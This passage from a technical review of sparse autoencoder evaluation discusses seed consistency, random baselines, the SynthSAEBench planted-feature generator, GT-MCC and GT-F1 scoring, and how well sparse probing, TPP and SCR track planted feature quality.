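Paulo and Belrose found more overlap across seeds for ReLU SAEs than for TopK ones, while Song and colleagues found that TopK and BatchTopK were the most consistent. One possible reason for the disagreement is that the ReLU SAEs in Song's study had many latents that rarely fired, and rare latents were generally much less consistent. In the TopK SAE, the average similarity was 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most frequent. A researcher who trained ReLU SAEs with fewer rare latents could get the opposite ranking.

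### What a random dictionary would score

Random directions also have some similarity to each other, especially after an algorithm picks the best pairing. The similarity between two sets of random directions gives a baseline, or null, for any consistency score.

The chance baseline depends heavily on the number of dimensions. By a rough calculation, matching two random dictionaries of 16,384 directions in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions would give an average similarity of about 0.14, so a PW-MCC of 0.80 is far above chance. But Song and colleagues also ran a synthetic test with 16 planted directions in only eight dimensions, where random directions would score roughly 0.6. TopK SAEs matched the planted directions with an average similarity of 0.97, and standard L1 SAEs with 0.63. The score of 0.63 looks like partial success without the baseline, but the standard SAEs may have recovered almost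 nothing.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* proposes reporting such a baseline with every score. In its main result, SAEs were trained with limited compute on a stored set of activations, and their reconstruction appeared to have converged while the similarity between decoders was still within 1.5% of the random baseline. Longer training raised the agreement between decoders, but agreement in when latents fire and what they do lagged. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* has the same abstract, so the two should count as one piece of evidence.

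According to the abstract, pairs of training runs also should not be treated as independent. Nine SAEs form 36 pairs, but each SAE appears in eight of them. One bad run would lower all eight scores, so a standard error that treats the 36 scores as independent would be too small.

A random baseline does not account for similarity that comes from SAEs starting with the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope began from the same random seed, so two of those SAEs could have similar latents partly because the latents started out similar.

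The same problem may affect Ghosh and colleagues' comparison of SAEs trained on less data with their 500-million-token reference. Two of their three examples of matched latents, 2782 and 1507, have the same index in both SAEs. With at least 16,000 latents in each SAE, this would almost never happen by chance. The SAEs probably started from the same weights. If so, the study measures how the amount of data changes the latents from a fixed start. Training from a new seed would probably give less overlap.

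This matters most for their weaker measure of agreement, which requires only that the encoder and decoder pairings choose the same partner for a latent. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, 66.6% of latents met this standard after 5 million tokens, though only 2.2% also passed the 0.7 cutoff. Ghosh and colleagues take the 66.6% as a sign that the SAE has already found recognisable counterparts. If both SAEs had the same initial weights, the matches could also reflect what remains of those weights. In one of the examples where the two latents have the same index, their similarity is below 0.2 and their descriptions are quite different.

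Their broader conclusion does not depend on this. After 50 million tokens, reconstruction and several benchmark scores were close to the reference, but only 28.9% of the BatchTopK latents and 47.3% of the ReLU latents were shared with it. Two SAEs can therefore score about the same while most of their latents differ. Judging how low 28.9% is would require knowing the overlap between two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens with different seeds. If that overlap were only 35%, then 28.9% would be close to the most one could expect from the SAE trained on less data.

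### Is a reproducible SAE a better one?

Song and colleagues argue that reproducible features make research cumulative. Describing thousands of latents takes a lot of work, and researchers must redo much of it if the next training run produces different latents. A feature that appears in only one run may also be an accident of initialisation. This matters for claims such as "the model has a feature for deception", because the evidence should not disappear when someone retrains the SAE.

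If two SAEs have both recovered the model's features, their learned directions for those features must be similar. Two directions that each have a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the true one are at most about 36 degrees apart, so their similarity to each other is at least 0.80. Low agreement on a feature therefore means that at least one SAE has not captured it well.

This argument applies only to features that both SAEs represent, accurately or not. A language model may have far more features than an SAE has latents, so two SAEs could each learn a different, correct selection. The unshared but interpretable latents that Paulo and Belrose found may be examples. An SAE that is too wide can also look inconsistent even when it recovers the features well. In another synthetic test, Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 planted features. Its similarity to the planted directions was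 0.95, but its PW-MCC was only 0.77. The first score uses only the best match for each of the 80 features, while PW-MCC covers all 160 latents. If the 80 spare latents had an average similarity of 0.59 across seeds, that alone would explain the gap.

PW-MCC can also miss agreement between SAEs that represent the same subspace with different directions. Suppose one SAE represents a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), while another uses (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Each matched pair has a similarity of only 0.71, although both SAEs cover the same plane. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and others, which found that unstable features tend to lie in small subspaces that are reproducible and contribute little to reconstruction. This kind of instability may not matter much to someone who wants to know which subspace the model uses, but it would matter to someone who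 wants to name each latent.

High agreement does not show that the features are correct either. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data varies most, gives the same directions every time, but they rarely correspond to single concepts. SAEs trained from different seeds can also share an error. The training loss rewards feature absorption, so every run might fold "starts with S" into its latent for "short", and the runs would then agree on a faulty latent.

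The best evidence that consistency tracks correctness comes from Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*. They replaced the SAE's encoder with a slower procedure that optimises the latents separately for each input, then compared this method with six kinds of SAE in 16 settings on synthetic data. Across all methods and settings, the similarity between decoders from different training runs correlated at 0.90 with their similarity to the planted directions. The correlation for the strengths of the latents was 0.99.

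These correlations may exaggerate how useful consistency is for choosing an SAE. The 16 settings ranged from easy to very hard, and every method tends to score lower on both consistency and recovery in the hard ones. This alone could produce a high correlation, even if consistency were a poor guide to which method was best in a given setting. A researcher who works on one language model needs the correlation between consistency and recovery across methods within a single setting.

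Choi and colleagues also show how a poor dictionary can score high on consistency. On the image model CLIP, an early version of their method had an average decoder similarity of 0.84 between training runs, but 9,270 of its 12,288 latents were duplicates, pointing in nearly the same direction as others. Copies of an easily learned direction will match copies of the same direction in the next run, which raises the average. After the team added a penalty for duplicates and another correction, only one duplicate remained, and the similarity fell to 0.78.

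On real models, the full method was more consistent than the average SAE in the comparison, by 17.6% for the decoder and 35.9% for the strengths of the latents. Its gains over the best SAE on each measure were 1.9% and 13.3%. But it did not do better on sae-probes. On Pythia-160M, it tied with BatchTopK at 0.73 when the probe used one latent and scored slightly lower with five, at 0.78 against 0.80. So more reproducible features did not make concepts easier to detect with a few latents, although the probes may not be sensitive enough to detect a benefit.

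Chanin's Matryoshka panel could test the connection more directly. He has published the SAEs, with three training seeds per variant, so anyone could match latents across seeds and compare the overlap with a random baseline. If the most reproducible variant also scored highest on sae-probes, the two measures would support each other. If a different variant came first on each of mean squared error, sae-probes and reproducibility, a researcher would have to decide which property mattered for the intended use.

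## Synthetic activations with planted features

Agreement between training runs can show that an SAE is consistent, but not that its latents are correct. To check correctness, researchers need data whose features they chose themselves. *SynthSAEBench* generates such data without a language model, by adding up directions from a planted set of 16,384. Researchers then train an SAE on these activations and compare its latents with the planted directions and their firings.

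### Earlier tests with known features

Planted data is older than SAEs. Researchers in dictionary learning, which studies how to write signals as sparse sums, had long tested their algorithms on random sparse vectors. In 2022, "Toy Models of Superposition" brought the idea into interpretability with experiments that trained tiny networks on a few invented features to find out when superposition occurs.

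Later tests used networks trained on real tasks, and Chanin cites two from 2024. One, led by Adam Karvonen, used models trained on Othello and chess, where the state of the board gives a list of facts that a good SAE might find. The other, led by Aleksandar Makelov, built supervised dictionaries for a single language task and used them as the standard for judging SAEs. Both teams had to assume that the network represents the facts they had listed. Planted data avoids that assumption because it contains only what the researcher put in, but it does not come from a real network.

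### How SynthSAEBench makes an activation

The generator makes each activation in five steps.

1. It draws 25 shared random numbers εₖ, plus a private one ηᵢ for each feature, all from a standard normal distribution. It combines them into

   gᵢ = Σₖ Fᵢₖεₖ + √δᵢ · ηᵢ

The weight Fᵢₖ controls how much shared number k affects feature i, and δᵢ = 1 − Σₖ Fᵢₖ² keeps the variance at 1. Features with similar weights tend to fire together.

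2. Feature i fires if gᵢ exceeds a cutoff that depends on its firing probability pᵢ:

   zᵢ = 1 if gᵢ > Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ), otherwise 0

   Here Φ⁻¹ gives the cutoff that a standard normal number exceeds with probability pᵢ.

3. Each firing feature gets a strength, where ξᵢ is another standard normal number:

   cᵢ = zᵢ · max(0, μᵢ + σᵢξᵢ)

4. The generator applies the hierarchy. It sets a child's strength to zero if the parent is off. If several children of one parent are still on, it keeps one at random. It then multiplies that child's strength by the parent's strength divided by the parent's average strength.

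5. It adds up the directions, each multiplied by its strength, and a fixed bias b:

   a = Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ + b

In the standard configuration, SynthSAEBench-16k, the directions are nearly random unit vectors in 768 dimensions. The base firing probabilities run from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest, and the average strengths fall from 5 to 4. The hierarchy has 128 trees with three levels below the root, and every feature above the bottom level has four children. Each tree therefore has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features, for a total of 10,880. The other 5,504 features have no parent or children. On average, 34 features are active at once.

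A small example has four features in three dimensions. "Animal" fires on 20% of samples and has two children, "dog" and "bird", which should each fire on 5%. "Outdoors", a separate feature, fires on 10%. Step 4 will switch off many of the children, so the generator first draws them at a higher rate. It divides 5% by the parent's probability and multiplies by a correction for the competing sibling, which gives 0.05 / 0.20 × (1 + 0.05 / 0.20) ≈ 0.31.

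Suppose there is one shared number, and it comes out at 1.2. Animal and outdoors each have a weight of 0.5 on it, and the children have a weight of 0. If animal's private number is 0.6, then its g is 0.5 × 1.2 + √0.75 × 0.6 = 1.12. The rest of the sample could go like this:

| | Animal | Dog | Bird | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.28 |
| g | 1.12 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.38 |
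| Strength drawn | 5.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| After keeping one child | 5.5 | 4.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| After scaling by the parent | 5.5 | 4.4 | 0 | 5.0 |

All four features pass their cutoffs, but animal and outdoors pass only because the shared number raised both. Dog and bird cannot both stay on, and here the random choice keeps dog. Animal's strength is 5.5, which is 10% above the average of 5.0, so dog's strength also rises by 10%.

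Let the directions be (1, 0, 0) for animal, (0, 1, 0) for dog, (0, 0, 1) for bird and (0.6, 0, 0.8) for outdoors, with a bias of (0.4, 0, 0.3). The activation is

a = 5.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 4.4 × (0, 1, 0) + 5.0 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) + (0.4, 0, 0.3) = (8.9, 4.4, 4.3)

The SAE receives only these three numbers. The activation extends 4.3 along the "bird" feature's direction even though that feature is off, because the "outdoors" feature's direction overlaps with it. Superposition always causes some interference like this.

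### GT-MCC and GT-F1

Chanin's audit uses two of the benchmark's scores as ground truth. GT-MCC compares directions. Like the PW-MCC of Song's team, it is the average cosine similarity of one-to-one pairs, but it pairs the SAE's decoder directions with the planted directions instead of another SAE's. Suppose three latents have these similarities to three planted features:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
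|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Latent 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Latent 3 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.96 |

Latents 1 and 2 are both closest to feature 1, but only one can be paired with it. Pairing latent 1 with feature 1 and latent 2 with feature 2 gives a total of 0.96 + 0.60 + 0.96 = 2.52. Swapping the two gives 0.28 + 0.80 + 0.96 = 2.04. The first pairing has the higher total, so GT-MCC is 2.52 / 3 = 0.84.

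GT-F1 measures whether latents fire at the right times. It compares each latent with the planted feature closest to it in direction, and two latents may share a feature. For each latent,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the samples on which both fire, FP those on which only the latent fires, and FN those on which only the feature fires. Suppose that in 100 samples feature 1 fires 20 times and feature 3 fires 10 times.

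- Latent 1 fires 20 times, 18 of them with feature 1. Its F1 is 36 / (36 + 2 + 2) = 0.90.
- Latent 2 fires 15 times, 12 of them with feature 1. Its F1 is 24 / (24 + 3 + 8) = 0.69.
- Latent 3 fires exactly when feature 3 does, so its F1 is 1.

The average, GT-F1, is 0.86. Feature 2 does not affect it because no latent is closest to that feature. An SAE with 4,096 copies of one perfect latent would have a GT-F1 of 1, though its GT-MCC would be below 0.1. *SynthSAEBench* therefore also reports uniqueness, the number of different features that the latents are closest to, divided by the number of latents. Uniqueness is 2/3 in this example.

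Now suppose latent 3 fires on 40 samples instead of 10, including all 10 where feature 3 fires. Its F1 drops to 20 / (20 + 30) = 0.40, and GT-F1 falls from 0.86 to 0.66. GT-MCC stays at 0.84 because it depends only on the decoder.

The same difference appears in the 35 SAEs that Chanin trained on this data. As L0 rises from 15 to 45, GT-F1 falls steadily for four of the five architectures and peaks at an L0 of about 25–30 for Matryoshka SAEs, while GT-MCC rises slightly or levels off. So even when the true features are known, the choice of score affects which L0 looks best.

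### The realistic range of GT-MCC

As with PW-MCC, the baseline for GT-MCC is the score of random directions, not 0. The cosine similarity of two random directions in D dimensions is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 1/√D, or 0.036 for D = 768. The largest of N such values is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations from zero, so a random latent's best similarity is near

√(2 ln N / D) = √(2 × 9.70 / 768) ≈ 0.16

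The exact distribution gives a slightly lower average of about 0.15. *SynthSAEBench* reports the same value for the similarity between a planted direction and its nearest neighbour, its measure of superposition. Its appendix gives the approximation as √(ln N / D), but that yields 0.11, so a factor of 2 seems to be missing inside the square root.

Requiring one-to-one matches barely lowers the baseline. Among 4,096 random latents, about one in nine would have its closest feature matched to another latent, but its second-closest feature would be nearly as similar. An SAE with random latents would therefore have a GT-MCC of about 0.15, compared with 0.56 to 0.79 for Chanin's trained SAEs.

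A GT-MCC of 1 is possible, since someone could copy 4,096 planted directions into a decoder, but training is unlikely to produce it. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026), one of the benchmark's creators trained only a decoder with 4,096 latents, gave it the correct firings, and got a GT-MCC of about 0.87. When an SAE has fewer latents than there are features, a latent's direction reconstructs activations better if it leans towards features that often fire with that latent but have no latent of their own.

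### Which architectures recover the features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE architectures with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45, using five seeds for each. Matryoshka SAEs had poor reconstruction but the best latents, with a GT-MCC of 0.78 and a GT-F1 of about 0.88. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs performed about equally well, behind Matryoshka.

The four-feature example shows how Matching Pursuit SAEs can reconstruct best and still score poorly on features. Suppose one already has the four correct directions and may pick three latents for (8.9, 4.4, 4.3):

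1. Animal fits best, with a strength of 8.9, just ahead of outdoors at 8.8. That leaves (0, 4.4, 4.3).
2. Dog fits best, with a strength of 4.4. That leaves (0, 0, 4.3).
3. Bird fits best, with a strength of 4.3, ahead of outdoors at 3.4. Nothing is left.

The reconstruction is perfect, but the SAE has activated the bird feature, which was off, and missed the outdoors feature, which was on. Overlaps in the benchmark are much smaller, but there are thousands of directions to choose from. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536. More superposition made reconstruction worse for the other architectures but better for Matching Pursuit, even as Matching Pursuit's GT-MCC and GT-F1 fell. They conclude that its more flexible encoder fits the interference.

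They also trained a logistic regression probe for each of the 4,096 most common features. These probes averaged an F1 of 0.974, well above the best SAE's 0.88. Kantamneni's team found a similar result on language models. However, the comparison favours the probes, because they learn from the correct labels and each has its own firing threshold, chosen to maximise F1 on held-out samples. An SAE latent counts as firing whenever its activation is above zero, so weak, accidental firings lower its score.

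The lead of the Matryoshka SAEs also calls for caution. Their inner dictionaries had 128, 512 and 2,048 latents, the same as the numbers of features in the top three levels of the planted hierarchy. Nobody could match the sizes this well for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also gave these SAEs a special training term that revives dead latents and improves their scores. Matryoshka SAEs still led when the hierarchy had six levels below the roots and only two children per parent, and they also did well on SAEBench, which has no planted hierarchy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the pattern as stable across all their variations, but they also report that standard L1 SAEs had the highest GT-MCC when the strengths of features varied a lot.

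Korznikov and colleagues got a different ranking on the same benchmark. They measured recovery as the average best cosine similarity between true and learned features, without one-to-one matching:

| Architecture | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

TopK's lead does not contradict the original results, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK. But Matryoshka SAEs came last here, behind BatchTopK, which reverses the original order. Korznikov's team reused the settings from their own synthetic experiment, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned some of their settings to this data. The two teams also measured recovery differently. We can't tell which difference caused the reversal until someone runs both sets of SAEs through one evaluation. Even when the true features are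 known, which architecture comes out best can evidently still depend on how well each one was trained.

### Scores after a few days of optimisation

*Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* soon raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, and GT-MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. The author had the language model Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly propose, run and write up experiments on SynthSAEBench-16k, with occasional suggestions, and reached these scores within about two days. One change, taken from a 2010 dictionary-learning paper, makes the encoder refine its first estimate of the latents over a few steps. With too many steps, reconstruction improved but the latents stopped tracking the planted features, much as with Matching Pursuit.

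A commenter on the post reported an F1 of 0.989 from a different method, which removes active latents that contribute little to the reconstruction. This is higher than the probes' 0.974, so the probes' score is not an upper limit. The result also supports the idea that much of the original gap came from accidental firings, which would be easier to fix than wrong directions.

The author suspects that Claude optimised partly for the quirks of this one synthetic model. Early tests on language models were mixed. The new encoder seemed to break at the setting that worked on synthetic data, and at gentler settings the author could not distinguish its effect from noise in SAEBench.

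### Is the planted data realistic enough?

Each planted feature is a single direction, and each activation is a sum of these features. This assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which may not hold for every concept in a language model. For example, some models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes at least two dimensions. The planted directions are also unrelated to each other, so the direction for "dog" would be no closer to the one for "animal" than to the one for "outdoors".

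The strength of the hierarchy and of the correlations is also a guess, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge. Outside the hierarchy, the correlations are weak. The weights in the standard configuration imply a typical correlation of about 0.05, positive or negative, between the normal draws for two features. They raised the scale of these weights from 0.1 to 0.25 and found only modest effects. But the generator shrinks all the weights if the shared numbers would account for more than 99% of any feature's variance. With 25 shared numbers, this happens from a scale of about 0.13 upward, which keeps the typical correlation near 0.08. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effects of strong correlations.

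Another objection is that the SAE has only a quarter as many latents as there are features, so it cannot represent them all. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that this is realistic, since SAEs for language models are almost certainly too narrow as well, and that a good architecture should learn clean features anyway. That is a reasonable goal, but it means that part of an SAE's shortfall comes from the training objective rather than the architecture, as the decoder that stopped at 0.87 suggests.

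SAEs can fail even when they have enough latents, so a lack of latents cannot be the whole problem. Korznikov and colleagues also ran a version of their synthetic experiment in which every feature was equally common. With one latent per feature, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the task was possible, but BatchTopK recovered only 3 of 3,200.

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, planted 256 features in 64 dimensions and trained 200 SAEs with at least 256 latents each. The SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but none recovered all the features at a cosine similarity of 0.95, and their latents fired 10 to 28 times as densely as the planted features. Depending on the settings, the typical feature's best-matching latent had a similarity between 0.47 and 0.73, compared with about 0.35 for random directions. Training for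 twice as long at the most successful setting changed almost nothing. The SAEs also failed when no feature depended on another, so hierarchy did not cause the failure. But Plascencia tested only the original ReLU design with an L1 penalty, and the result may not apply to SAEs that fix L0 directly.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso respond to doubts about realism mainly by arguing that the benchmark is a favourable case for SAEs, because its features are linear directions, as SAEs assume. An architecture that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on a language model, and nonlinear features can't explain the failure. They add that the benchmark reproduces several patterns seen in language models, including the good latents and poor reconstruction of Matryoshka SAEs.

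This argument works only if the planted data is easier than real activations in every way that matters, and superposition may be an exception. The paper estimates that a billion random features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would produce about the same nearest-neighbour similarity, 0.15. *How much superposition is there*, a LessWrong post, points out that even trillions of features would overlap less in the 4,000 or more dimensions of larger models. An SAE could therefore fail on the benchmark because of interference that would be milder in a large model. Researchers can test this by repeating the experiment with more dimensions, as the paper did for up to 1,536.

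The reproduced patterns are weaker support than they seem, because the authors knew them when they designed the generator. The benchmark would be more convincing if it predicted the ranking of new architectures before anyone tested them on a language model. Claude's SAE was an early chance to do this, but it has not yet produced a clear gain.

A high score on planted data shows that an SAE can recover sparse, linear features with roughly these frequencies and dependencies, but not that a language model has such features or that the SAE would find them there.

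Testing a metric is less demanding than predicting the best architecture. It mainly requires SAEs of known and varying quality, and tasks similar to the real ones, to check whether better SAEs get higher scores. Chanin was able to run this check for sparse probing, TPP and SCR, though he lists his reliance on a single kind of synthetic model as a limitation.

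## Whether metric scores track planted quality

GT-MCC and GT-F1 give every synthetic SAE a known quality, so a sound metric should put the better SAEs first. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench-16k, one for each combination of five architectures and seven L0 levels from 15 to 45. He scored them all on synthetic versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR, and compared each metric's ranking with the true one using Spearman's rank correlation, which for n SAEs is

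ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is again the difference between an SAE's two ranks. If two rankings of 35 SAEs have nothing to do with each other, ρ falls outside ±0.33 only about 5% of the time. The real margin is wider, because two SAEs of the same architecture with L0 levels of 25 and 30 are nearly the same SAE.

Autointerp and RAVEL have no synthetic versions, because they need real text and a real language model. The synthetic suite has only one version of sparse probing, so it does not separately test sae-probes, the metric Chanin recommends most strongly.

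### The synthetic tasks

Chanin averaged his main results over three task seeds, each of which produces a new pool of 60,000 activations and a new set of tasks. Because the SAEs have 4,096 latents, he assumes that they learn roughly the 4,096 features that fire most often. In this section, "common" refers to those features and "rare" to the other 12,288.

The sparse probing suite has 92 tasks. The simplest kind is to detect whether a single feature, such as feature 1,347, is firing. The evaluation works as it does on real text, here with k = 1, 4 or 16. If an SAE has a clean latent for feature 1,347, the probe needs only that latent.

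Other tasks combine two or three features, since a concept people name may not match a single feature in the model. For example, a model might represent "is the letter L" as "capital L or lowercase l". In one synthetic task, the answer is yes if features 12 and 123 both fire or if feature 1,037 fires.

Tasks on rare features are negative controls. The SAE should have no latent for feature 12,492, for example, so accuracy on that feature should not depend on how good the SAE is. Mixed tasks combine a common feature with a rare one.

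For TPP, Chanin needed mutually exclusive classes, like professions in a dataset where each person has only one. He used 60 groups of four siblings from the bottom of the planted hierarchy, because only one sibling in a group can fire at a time. In the group of features 2,688 to 2,691, for example, deleting the latents for feature 2,688 should lower the accuracy of that feature's probe but not of the other three. Half of the groups are common and half are rare.

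SCR needs two features that can occur together, so the target feature T and the unwanted feature S come from different trees. T stands in for profession and S for gender. The biased probe learns T from activations where T and S are either both on or both off. Every combination of T and S has to occur at least 100 times in the pool, which left 9, 11 and 12 tasks for the three task seeds. No pair of rare features met this requirement, so SCR has no negative control.

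Firing rates restrict these tasks more than the paper's examples suggest. In one mixed task, the goal is to predict whether features 2,143 and 15,873 are both firing. The first fires on less than 1% of activations and the second on about 0.05%, so if they are independent, they would fire together less than once in 60,000 activations. The mixed tasks that had enough positive cases were probably "or" combinations, in which the common feature supplies most of the positives, making them much like tasks on common features alone. The example pair for SCR, features 317 and 1,422, would fire together only 10 to 15 times, far short of 100. The pairs that passed must involve much more frequent features, so the SCR results cover only a small part of each dictionary.

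### Correlations with GT-MCC

These are the correlations for the trained SAEs. The three settings are k = 1, 4 and 16 for sparse probing and N = 10, 100 and 500 for TPP and SCR.

| Score and tasks | Smallest setting | Middle setting | Largest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one common feature | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combined common features | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
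| Sparse probing, mixed | +0.55 | +0.65 | +0.82 |
| Sparse probing, one rare feature | +0.01 | +0.23 | +0.19 |
| Sparse probing, combined rare features | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 |
| TPP, common groups | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP, rare groups | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing behaves as a sound metric should. Its correlations are clearly positive on common features and weak or negative on rare ones. Chanin treats k = 16 as the standard setting, where correlations on common and mixed tasks range from +0.49 to +0.87. Karvonen and colleagues focus on k = 1, where the range is +0.48 to +0.70. The evidence for k = 1 may also be thinner, since the appendix plots nonstandard settings using only 15 of the 35 SAEs.

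At k = 16, sparse probing accuracy on single common features is above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, even though their GT-MCC ranges from 0.56 to 0.79. The ranking therefore depends on a few errors per thousand activations, which probably explains why the correlation drops from +0.76 at k = 4 to +0.49 at k = 16. For combined features, which are harder to classify, the correlation keeps rising with k.

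Saturation may be less of a problem on language models. The 65k Gemma Scope SAE scores 0.72 on SAEBench's sparse probing at k = 1 and 0.85 at k = 5, so better SAEs have room to score higher. Planted features are unusually easy to probe because each is exactly one direction and the labels contain no mistakes.

TPP at top-10 is essentially uncorrelated with GT-MCC on common groups. At every setting, the correlation is higher on the rare groups, for which the SAE should have no latents. Chanin suspects TPP is detecting some mixing of common and rare features. Such mixing is likely, since *SynthSAEBench* notes that training encourages it in SAEs with fewer latents than features.

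But the correlation on the rare groups can be high even if the scores there are low, because Spearman's ρ uses only the order of the SAEs. TPP could score every SAE between 0.001 and 0.010 on rare groups and still correlate at +0.75 with quality. That would be a much smaller fault than scoring the rare groups as highly as the common ones. Publishing the average scores for both kinds of group would show which is true.

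SCR's correlation with planted quality falls from +0.65 at top-10 to −0.64 at top-500, where better SAEs tend to score lower. This is probably because S consists of only one or two planted features. A good SAE represents S with one or two latents, so nearly all of the 500 deletions remove latents unrelated to S and can only do harm. A poor SAE that spreads S over many latents keeps benefiting as more latents are deleted.

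Gender in a language model probably involves many features, so a good SAE might need more deletions there. Deleting 500 latents also removes 12% of the dictionary in these small SAEs (4,096 latents), compared with 1.5% in Chanin's Gemma SAEs (32,768 latents). The top-500 result is therefore weak evidence about SCR on Gemma at the same N.

The sign change is still a problem at smaller settings. Chanin finds a positive correlation up to top-20, the setting that Karvonen and colleagues emphasise, but a correlation of −0.31 at top-50. Karvonen's team had reported that trends on real models were similar from 5 to 50 latents. On planted data, moving from 20 to 50 would change the metric from favouring better SAEs to mildly favouring worse ones.

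### Sparsity as a shared cause

The 35 SAEs differ in L0 as well as architecture, and this can produce a high correlation even if a metric gets every comparison between architectures wrong. Here is an invented example with two architectures at three L0 levels:

| SAE | True quality | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| A, L0 = 15 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| B, L0 = 15 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| A, L0 = 30 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| B, L0 = 30 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
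| A, L0 = 45 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| B, L0 = 45 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

The metric scores B above A at every L0, although A is better each time. Each SAE is one rank out of place, so Σd² is 6 and ρ is 1 − 36/210 = +0.83. The correlation is still high because both columns rise with L0. A researcher who used the metric to choose between A and B at a fixed L0 would always choose the worse one.

Something like this could affect the real results, because as L0 increases, GT-MCC rises slowly or levels off, while GT-F1 mostly falls. On language models, Karvonen and colleagues found that TPP scores in particular are higher at high L0. If synthetic TPP scores also rise with L0, they should correlate negatively with GT-F1 and weakly with GT-MCC. At top-10, the correlation is −0.69 with GT-F1 and −0.03 with GT-MCC. The same cause could explain some of sparse probing's success, since the probe has more active latents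 to choose from when L0 is high.

Chanin could check this without training anything new. At each of the seven L0 levels, he would rank the five architectures by the metric and by GT-MCC, compute ρ between the two rankings, and then average the seven values. A ρ from only five SAEs is very noisy, but the average would be less so. This check would also match how researchers use benchmarks, which is to compare architectures at similar sparsity.

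### Two standards of quality

Chanin counts a metric as successful if it tracks either GT-MCC or GT-F1. He reasons that the two measure different aspects of an SAE and do not always peak at the same L0. These are the correlations with both at his standard settings, with two larger values of N for comparison:

| Score | GT-MCC | GT-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one common feature, k = 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
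| Sparse probing, combined common features, k = 16 | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| Sparse probing, mixed, k = 16 | +0.82 | +0.46 |
| TPP, common groups, top-10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, common groups, top-500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, top-10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, top-500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

The rule is too lenient, because a metric can pass on one measure while ranking SAEs backwards on the other. TPP at top-500 would pass because its correlation with GT-MCC is +0.60, even though SAEs whose latents fire at the right times tend to score lower on TPP. A stricter rule would require a clear correlation with one measure and no clear negative correlation with the other. The sparse probing scores above would all still pass, since a correlation of −0.22 is within the range of chance.

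SCR at top-10 would also pass, since it correlates positively with both measures, and more strongly than single-feature sparse probing does at k = 16. Arguments against SCR at this setting need other evidence, such as its decline during training for some SAEs and its low score for a perfect SAE.

TPP's −0.69 correlation with GT-F1 may not count against TPP. Faint, accidental firings lower a latent's F1 but may hardly matter when TPP deletes the latent. They also matter little to sparse probing because, as Chanin points out, the probe learns its own threshold. He uses this to explain why sparse probing follows GT-MCC more closely than GT-F1.

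That explanation is incomplete. GT-MCC depends only on the decoder and sparse probing only on the encoder, so the two metrics can agree only to the extent that training improves the encoder and decoder together. F1 with the best threshold for each latent would be a better standard for sparse probing, because it measures the encoder without penalising weak activations. If sparse probing also correlated well with this F1 score, that would be much more direct evidence for sparse probing.

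### Which features the SAEs learned

The division into common and rare tasks assumes that each SAE learns the 4,096 most frequent features. Frequent features contribute most to the reconstruction error, so training should favour them. But a latent may represent parts of several features because of the mixing that *SynthSAEBench* describes.

The SAEs may have failed to learn many features despite their GT-MCC scores. Since random latents would score about 0.15, an SAE with a GT-MCC of 0.56 could have learned half of its features almost perfectly, at 0.95, and the other half no better than chance. An SAE with a score of 0.79 could have learned 80% of its features that well and the rest no better than chance. The high probing accuracy at k = 16 shows that most common features can be read from a group of latents, but not that each feature has its own latent.

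TPP is the most exposed to this problem. The top three levels of the planted hierarchy contain 128 + 512 + 2,048 = 2,688 features, and every TPP group comes from the level below. The common groups therefore use only features 2,688 to 4,095, the least frequent third of the features the SAE is supposed to have. GT-MCC averages over the whole dictionary, so an SAE could be good overall and still lack the few latents that TPP tests. In that case, part of the near-zero correlation would come from the choice of tasks.

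Chanin could use the planted directions to check the assumption for each SAE by counting how many latents have their closest match among the first 4,096 features and how many among the rest. He could also compare scores with quality one group at a time, checking, for example, whether TPP for features 2,688 to 2,691 rises when an SAE has better latents for those four features. With 30 common groups and 35 SAEs, that would give 1,050 comparisons for each task seed, though they would not be independent.

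### Altered generators

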